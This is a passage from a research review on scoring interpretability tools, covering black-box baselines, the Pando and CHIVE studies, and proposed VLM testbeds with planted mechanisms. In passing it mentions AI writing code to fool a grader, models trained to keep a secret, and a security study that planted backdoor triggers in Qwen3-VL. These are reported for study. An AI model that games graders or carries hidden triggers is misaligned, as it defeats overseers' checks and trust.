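Researchers can also score explanations by whether they help someone predict the model's behavior. This works on both models with planted mechanisms and ordinary models, because a researcher can run either kind and check the predictions. It also requires a black-box baseline, since a tool is useful only if it adds to what the inputs and outputs already show.

Zhong and colleagues designed Pando around this point. Each of their text-only models answers yes or no to a description with ten fields, such as a car's price, colour and mileage. The answer depends on a hidden decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. The researchers trained some models to give only the answer, some to add the true reason and some to add a false reason based on unrelated fields. An agent saw ten of a model's answers, usually with one extra source of information, and predicted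 the model's other answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| What the model gives as its reason | Ten examples only | With the model's own explanation | With plain gradients | With RelP | With an SAE method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 79.7 | 74.9 |
| The true rule | 73.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 79.4 | 72.0 |
| A false rule | 75.0 | 73.1 | 77.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |

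RelP (relevance patching) computes gradients after replacing the network's nonlinear steps with linear ones specific to the input. It was the best tool in all three conditions, but asking the model directly worked better when the model was honest. The logit lens, circuit tracing and the SAE method gave no reliable benefit.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to what the scores measure. Whether a field was part of the hidden rule explained an additional 56% of the variation in field scores for RelP and 19% for plain gradients, but at most about 2% for the other methods. Logit lens scores mostly reflected which field the method was reading, whether or not the model used that field.

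RelP improved on the examples alone by only about 10 points when the agent had three examples, and by less as the number grew. On the models that gave false reasons, a simple vote among decision trees that fit the ten examples reached 78.5% without any access to the models' internals. That was almost the same as RelP, the best method that used the internals. However, the vote relies on knowing that the rule is a small tree, which nobody knows about an ordinary model. RelP was also clearly better than the vote at naming the relevant fields, which matters more for an explanation.

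Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add. Let Y be the model's answer to a new input X, D the examples, V the model's own explanation and W the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The term I is the information about the answer that the tool's output adds to what the predictor already has. If the output only repeats what is visible in the text, both I and the gain are zero.

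### Predicting ordinary behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, applied a similar test to behaviour that nobody had planted. Their pipeline, CHIVE, starts from real chatbot conversations and some transcripts involving tools. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and a language model flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

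In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), and it wrongly described "max" as the upper limit of the output in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, which indicates that the original names had caused it.

The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The final set for Gemma has 1,294 claims, about half of them true. The false claims are also plausible, because they come from hypotheses the agent considered worth testing.

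A predictor based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also call one of three tools up to five times to read Gemma's activations: an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in free text. None of them did better than the predictor that saw only the transcript. In the main runs, the tools changed AUROC by −0.005, −0.005 and −0.012 respectively. Across all the settings tested for the number of calls and tokens, the change was between −0.012 and +0.004 and was never distinguishable from zero. The results were similar for the text-only model Qwen3-8B and for predictors based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

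The predictors used the tools, whose outputs sometimes helped but about as often misled them or left out the relevant fact. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, which were already visible in the transcript, but the link between them was missing. Among the claims whose edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6%. In the terms of Zhong and colleagues' limit, the tools seem to have added almost no information.

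A black-box baseline also makes some earlier successes look less impressive. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of an odd behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without giving the cause and asked for the five most likely explanations. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. In one case, a model had ignored a calculator's wrong result and reported the right one because it had already worked out the answer itself. Both Claude models gave this reason as their first guess in every attempt.

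### Why Pando and CHIVE are not like for like

| | Pando | CHIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Copies of Gemma-2-2B with a planted rule | Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B, with nothing planted |
| Question for the predictor | What will the model decide about new inputs? | Will this edit change this behaviour? |
| What the baseline sees | Ten inputs and answers | A full transcript and a proposed cause |
| Tools | Gradients, logit lens, SAEs, circuit tracing | Activation oracle, natural-language autoencoder, SAEs |
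| Main score | Accuracy | AUROC and accuracy |

SAEs are the only type of tool that both Pando and CHIVE tested, and they gave no benefit on Pando's planted models or CHIVE's ordinary ones. The tools that helped in Pando were gradient methods, which CHIVE didn't include, so the two studies don't show that looking inside helps on planted models but fails on ordinary ones. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that intervene on the model because those would nearly run the experiment that the predictor has to forecast. Gradient attribution might be open to the same objection, since it estimates what an intervention would do.

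The baselines differ just as much. In Pando, the cars and prices are arbitrary, and general knowledge is little help in identifying which fields matter. In CHIVE, the predictor reads ordinary text and can use general knowledge of how language models go wrong. A strong baseline leaves less for a tool to add, as Pando's results with more examples suggest.

CHIVE can be compared more closely with earlier tests of the same three tools. Karvonen and colleagues chose them because all three had helped investigators find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Their explanation fits what Minder and colleagues found about narrow fine-tuning. When researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can look for a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the conversation. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so it doesn't stand out. This is evidence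 against the absolute claim for these tools, but the task changed along with the models, from finding a hidden subject to judging whether one thing caused another.

In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues caution against overinterpreting it. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple mistakes or odd choices, whereas Anthropic's published safety assessments use such tools on more sophisticated behaviour, such as code written to fool a grader. Models may represent such behaviour more distinctly. The researchers still conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They add that most case studies in Anthropic's assessments don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

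RelP's results give the ranking claim some support. It was the best tool on Pando's planted rules, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that it was also the best attribution method on MIB, which consists mostly of ordinary models. In their own tests on Llama-3.1 8B, it outperformed integrated gradients in almost every setting while needing one backward pass instead of ten. Pando scores methods on predicting decisions and MIB scores them on finding circuits, so the two scores are unlikely to share the same bias. But RelP is only one method, and Pando didn't include integrated gradients, its main rival on MIB.

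### Vision-language models

No study found so far scores the same set of methods on both VLMs with planted mechanisms and ordinary VLMs. The closest studies have no attribution method in common. Hasić and colleagues compared seven methods on a VLM with planted cues, but tried only their own on the ordinary VLM. Liang and colleagues compared three other methods on ordinary VLMs, without planted cues. CHIVE used Gemma-3-27B, which can process images, but its prompts were text.

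Separate studies have tested SAEs and transcoders on a testbed and on ordinary models. Korznikov and colleagues built a small text-only language model in which each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons and only eight can be active at a time. The layer's output is a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer and checked how closely each recovered the known vectors. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's.

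The testbed's ranking of transcoders above SAEs carried over to the VLM Gemma 3 4B on only one of two measures. The transcoders that Damianos and colleagues trained were better than SAEs at picking out the image patches that mattered, but had almost the same reconstruction error. The evidence on image patches comes from individual photographs. The testbed also suits the transcoder unusually well, because a transcoder that keeps only its eight strongest features has almost the same form as the layer it imitates, while Gemma's MLPs have no such limit on how many neurons are active.

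## How testbeds could be built to predict better

Directly comparing VLMs with planted mechanisms to ordinary VLMs would be most informative if the two differed in as few ways as possible. The table lists seven ways to reduce the differences, along with the attempts in multimodal models that a search of recent work found.

| Proposal | Difference it addresses | Attempts found in VLMs |
|---|---|---|
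| Plant one mechanism by several recipes at equal strength | Training recipe | None |
| Plant during ordinary training or by distillation | Training recipe | None |
| Plant in a pretrained VLM, using photographs | Model size, images | Cues and triggers, but no circuit |
| Edit one factor of a real photograph | Images | Several |
| Plant redundant or interacting routes | Spread over image and text | None |
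| Move in small steps from shapes to photographs and from small to large models | Images, model size | The two ends of a series |
| Register predictions about interventions | No ground truth in ordinary models | Predictions about behaviour only |

### One mechanism, several recipes

Suppose researchers want a VLM to call any kettle red when a small green sticker appears in the photograph. They could train one copy on conversations, another on preference pairs and a third on sticker examples mixed with ordinary data. They would adjust the training until each copy called the kettle red in about 80% of the photographs with the sticker. If the same interpretability method performed best on every copy, its success probably wouldn't depend on how the copies were trained.

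Szablewski and colleagues, who did this with text-only models, also measured how often the planted behaviour appeared where it shouldn't. It appeared in 0.14% of answers on average, and in no more than 1.0% for any trained model. They recommend that benchmark builders match and report the strength of the behaviour, and that nobody treat a single model's score as meaningful by itself. They didn't deliberately vary the strength of each behaviour. Training the same behaviour at strengths of, say, 20%, 50% and 80% would show how much of a method's success comes from strength alone.

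The main drawback is having to train and tune many models. VLMs add to the number because researchers can train the vision encoder, the projector or the language model, so seven recipes could become 21 variants. Even then, all 21 might share some feature that ordinary training doesn't produce.

### Planting during ordinary training

Researchers could plant mechanisms more realistically by altering a small part of a developer's own training data and repeating that stage of training. Depending on the quirk, Szablewski and colleagues rewrote answers in the preference data, added pairs from elsewhere or generated new pairs. For a VLM, researchers could add the sticker to some of the photographs in the instruction data and change the answers to match. This approach requires published training data and a lot of compute. Szablewski and colleagues changed only one late stage of training. They expect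 mechanisms planted earlier to be harder to detect, but haven't tested this.

Distillation would take less compute, with a student VLM learning from a sticker-trained teacher's answers to ordinary-looking photographs. The text-only results suggest that an integrated teacher, which takes more compute to train, adds little, since oracle accuracy was 4.8% for students of integrated teachers and 6.0% for students of teachers trained on preference pairs afterwards.

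However, the student might learn a different cue from the teacher's. If most of the stickers appeared in kitchens with white tiles, the student could respond to the tiles instead. The researchers would have to add and remove the sticker in new photographs to check whether it determines the student's answer.

### Planting in a pretrained VLM

Researchers have already planted cues in pretrained VLMs. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), a security study, attribution ranked the planted trigger word first in 499 of 500 cases on Qwen3-VL. That is a good result for one attribution procedure, but it doesn't show how competing methods compare, and the cue was a word rather than part of an image.

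*(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) comes close to planting a mechanism inside the model. It adds embeddings for the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs" to Qwen3-VL-2B to study grammatical number. The findings were highly consistent across four more pairs of embeddings, with one exception involving the gradient-based method AtP\*. The added embeddings are known, but Qwen's existing components process them.

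Planting a circuit would require interchange training. Researchers could assign the variable "sticker present" to four attention heads, run the VLM on photographs with and without a sticker, and train it until swapping those heads' activations between the two versions switched the answer. A strictness loss would stop other components from carrying the same information. Geiger and colleagues applied interchange training to a pretrained text model, so the method isn't limited to toy networks. But in a VLM with over a thousand heads, researchers could apply the strictness loss to only a small sample of components at each step, and the training might damage the model's other abilities.

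### Editing one factor of a photograph

Image editors can now produce many of the matched pairs that activation patching needs. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, use them to test whether VLMs' stated explanations match their behaviour. Applied to the kettle, their procedure would be:

1. Ask the editor to turn the red kettle blue and leave the rest of the photograph alone.
2. Locate the kettle with an object detector, outline it with a segmentation model and widen the outline slightly.
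3. Align the two images and mark the pixels that changed.
4. Keep the pair if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline changed and fewer than 30% of those outside did.

If a pair fails, the editor makes one more attempt, and about a fifth of the failed pairs then pass. The background limit is loose, since a pair can pass with nearly a third of its background changed.

Local edits to an image often cause unwanted changes elsewhere in it. For *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026) built 60 pairs of images in which a local edit changes whether an action is safe, such as crossing at a traffic light. Only 14 pairs are identical outside the intended region. Researchers could paste the edited region back into the original image, but this might leave a visible seam or the old object's shadow.

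Despite this, the pairs gave consistent results in three VLMs with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Copying the visual tokens of the edited region changed the safety verdict in earlier layers, and copying the last token changed it in later ones. Che and colleagues had seen the same shift when VLMs counted dots. Unwanted background changes could contribute to the effect, because the vision encoder can spread them into the edited region's tokens.

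Image editing is cheap. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) reports 4,396 successful edits from 5,079 attempts, which took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan, or roughly 0.15 yuan per success. Checking the edits by hand, as *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) does, takes more labour. The choice of editor can also affect the results, so *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) recreated 1,306 edited scenes with a different kind of inpainting model, and its main finding held. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) finds that current editors have trouble with continuous attributes and with attributes that affect one another, and that they often change whatever is most noticeable.

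A successful edit also provides less evidence than a planted cue. Ding and colleagues point out that a VLM may still recognise a car without its headlights because the tyres and windscreen are enough. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the headlights.

### Redundant and interacting routes

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank et al., 2026) reports a natural backup route in Qwen3-VL-4B. When the model names an object, the last token normally takes the information straight from the visual tokens. The researchers blocked that attention in every layer, and accuracy stayed the same on synthetic shapes and rose by 1.4 points on photographs. The question's tokens also contained the information, and the model could use them instead. Blocking connections alone would therefore suggest that the direct route is unimportant, although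 patching indicates that the model normally uses it.

To plant such a backup with SIIT, researchers would have to include it in the causal diagram, because the strictness loss trains the network not to depend on anything outside the diagram. The diagram could specify that the answer comes from the image, or from the caption if the image route is disabled. Training and testing would then need to cover every combination of working and disabled routes. Two routes have four combinations and five have 32, so the amount of training and testing grows quickly as routes are added.

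Some of the technique comes from work on small text transformers. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Evan, a participant in the MATS research programme, described training several known circuits into one network so that they shared an MLP. Evan swapped random sets of unused components during training to discourage unplanned backups, as Gupta and colleagues did for their later models. Evan hoped that sharing an MLP would produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, as in ordinary models, but didn't have time to test this.

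### From shapes to photographs in small steps

If a ranking changes between a set of shapes and a set of photographs, it is hard to say why, because the images differ in so many ways. A graded series would change one thing at a time:

1. one shape on a plain background
2. several shapes on a plain background
3. shapes on top of photographs
4. cut-out objects pasted into photographs
5. photographs with one edited object
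6. unedited photographs

Salazar and colleagues compared the two ends of such a series, single shapes and photographs, and found that information took a different route through the model in each. They asked Qwen3-VL-4B where an object was, then replaced the activations of the text tokens with those from a run on another image that had a different answer. The model gave the other image's answer in none of the tests with single shapes, but in 90% of those with photographs.

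They suggest that clutter in the photographs may be responsible. But they made the photograph pairs by mirroring whole images, whereas in the synthetic pairs they moved a single shape. Researchers could use the intermediate steps to separate these explanations, but they would have to keep the prompt's wording fixed, because adding a list of possible answers made object recognition depend more on the text tokens.

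The same approach works for model size. Six image types and four model sizes from one family make 24 combinations, and each may need new planting and tuning. Salazar and colleagues report that their main findings also hold in the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL. That makes extrapolating to larger models less uncertain, but the largest models in the series would still be open models.

### Registering predictions

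Researchers can still check an explanation of an ordinary VLM, which has no planted mechanism, against experiments they haven't run yet. They would turn a method's output into a precise forecast, such as "replacing this head's activation will lower the probability of 'red' by at least 0.3". They would publish the forecast, the images to be used and the results that would count as failure, then run the intervention. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that this kind of prediction is the strongest form of evaluation. As in CHIVE, the forecasts would have to beat those of someone who hadn't seen the explanation.

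Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, followed much of this procedure in a study of behaviour, testing how a VLM's accuracy depends on the format of the possible answers. Frontera Del Valle registered the hypotheses, exclusions and failure conditions before writing the code, and two predictions were wrong. One was that a measure of whether a model uses a coordinate system would predict its accuracy with two new systems. Registration makes such failures harder to leave out, but it doesn't prevent bad measurements. Frontera Del Valle reports five occasions when the scoring made a capable model look incapable.

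Forecasts about interventions also need a fair scoring rule. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for the average effect over a stated set of inputs and interventions. These intervals remain valid even if researchers decide when to stop by looking at the results so far. But the forecast may hold only for those inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between ablation's effects on familiar and unfamiliar data in networks trained on bracket sequences.

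### Guarantees that a circuit is stable

Another check that needs no ground truth is whether a method returns the same circuit when the examples change slightly. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn this check into a mathematical guarantee for any circuit-discovery method:

1. Randomly delete each example in the dataset with probability p.
2. Run the method on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
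3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Keep a component if the method selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, allowing for sampling error. Rule it out if the method rejects it that often, and otherwise make no decision.

The decisions to keep or exclude a component then hold, with 99.9% confidence, for every dataset that differs from the original by at most r additions, removals or replacements:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

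With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the ratio is log 0.55 / log 0.6 = 1.17, so the radius r is 1 and the guarantee covers a single change. At the same τ, a radius of 59, the largest reported, would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. Caching keeps the computing time to about 2.4 times that of a single run.

Anani and colleagues tested circuit certification on image classifiers and GPT-2 small. On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits from a ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while uncertified circuits reached 83% with 70% of the components. The researchers leave tests on multimodal models to future work.

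The guarantee shows that a circuit is stable but not that it is correct, so a method that always returned the same ten irrelevant heads would pass. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits were right 94% of the time, while the full network was right only 7% of the time. A faithful circuit should reproduce the network's mistakes too. The accuracy test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, a weakness it shares with Vi-CD's test.

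The method can also miss redundant heads. If two heads are interchangeable and the method picks each in half of the runs, neither reaches the threshold and the certified circuit omits both. A testbed with planted backups could measure how often this happens.

### What realism costs

One objection to all these proposals is that builders know less about a testbed as it becomes more realistic. They know every coordinate of a compiled network, but in a fine-tuned VLM they know only the cue they planted, and a distilled student may not have learned even that cue. So if a method disagrees with the answer key on a very realistic testbed, the key could be wrong.

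A testbed can still rank methods correctly when its answer key contains some errors. Suppose each test is a yes/no question, and method A is right 90% of the time and method B 70%. If the key is wrong on a random 20% of questions, A scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and B scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. The gap shrinks, but A still ranks first. This works only if the errors affect both methods equally. An object mask that leaves out the relevant background systematically favours methods that mark objects, and more data would make the wrong ranking look more certain.

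Researchers can also limit a test to the parts of a mechanism they know. They can grade a heat map without knowing the circuit, by keeping only the inputs where adding or removing the cue changes the model's answer. This approach is much weaker for circuits, because nobody has yet planted one in a large VLM.

A third option is to use artificial and realistic testbeds together. The artificial ones have a reliable answer key, and the realistic ones show whether the ranking of methods holds under more ordinary conditions. Getting the same ranking on both would be reassuring, but if the ranking changed where the key was less certain, researchers couldn't tell whether the method or the key was wrong.

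### More testbeds or more random seeds

A researcher with a fixed budget can build more testbeds or retrain the same testbed with more random seeds. Generalizability theory, developed for educational and psychological tests, offers a way to compare these options. Its coefficient G estimates how reliably the average scores separate the methods, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly):

G = V(method) / [V(method) + V(method by testbed)/n + V(error)/(n r)]

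Here n is the number of testbeds and r is the number of seeds for each. V(method) is the variance in the methods' overall performance. V(method by testbed) is the variance from different methods doing better on different testbeds. V(error) is the remaining variance, including chance differences between seeds. The example uses invented variances of 4, 12 and 6.

| Testbeds | Seeds each | Models trained | G |
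|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 2) = 0.22 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 4 / (4 + 12 + 0.2) = 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | 4 / (4 + 2 + 0.33) = 0.63 |

Extra seeds reduce only the last term, so with a single testbed G cannot exceed 4/16 = 0.25. Extra testbeds reduce the last two terms. With three seeds each, it would take 14 testbeds to reach a G of 0.80.

The real variances are unknown for VLMs. Reshuffling the training data had little effect in the text-only cake models, which suggests that results vary less between seeds than between testbeds.

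G describes how well the ranking would hold on new testbeds of the same kind, not on a frontier VLM. If all six testbeds came from narrow fine-tuning, a high G would show only that the ranking holds for narrowly fine-tuned models.

### An illustrative study of three attribution methods

The following illustrative design compares EAGLE, IGOS++ and TAM, which *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) ran on several open VLMs. IGOS++ uses gradients and TAM uses activations.

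1. **Build six testbeds.** Train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer "red" when a small mark appears in a photograph. Use conversations, preference pairs and distillation. For each recipe, build one version with a single mark and another with two marks, either of which is enough. Match how often the models follow the marks, and use three seeds, for a total of 18 models.
2. **Score recovery.** Use only photographs in which removing all the marks changes the answer. The score is the share of each mark covered by the top 5% of the heat map, averaged over the marks. A map that finds only one of two redundant marks scores 0.5.
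3. **Register the prediction.** Calculate G, since a low value would mean that the testbeds give no clear ranking to carry over. Then publish the ranking, the exclusions and the conditions for success.
4. **Edit ordinary photographs.** Choose 200 photographs and edit five elements of each, one at a time. In the kitchen these might be the kettle, stove, window, curtains and lamp. At the success rate reported above, 1,000 usable edits would take about 1,155 attempts and cost about 150 yuan. Checking each attempt for a minute would take 19 hours. Editing every pair of elements as well, to detect redundancy, would require another 2,000 edits.
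5. **Score the methods on ordinary VLMs.** Use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B. For each photograph, rank the elements by their average heat and by how much editing them changes the answer's probability, then correlate the two rankings.

The comparison needs two controls. One is a map that always marks the object named in the question. The other is a language model that guesses the most important element from the photograph and the question.

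Three methods can be ranked in only six orders, so a match on one VLM would happen by chance one time in six. The study would support the ranking claim if the testbeds' order reappeared on all three VLMs, with differences too large to be chance, and the top method beat both controls. It would undermine the claim if a different method came first on all three VLMs by a similarly clear margin. If the rankings differed between VLMs, no single testbed ranking could be right for all of them. If the differences between methods were small and uncertain, the result would be inconclusive.

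The results would support conclusions only about open VLMs of roughly this size. Outsiders could repeat the edits on a frontier VLM if its developer exposed answer probabilities, but only the developer could compute the IGOS++ and TAM maps needed for comparison.
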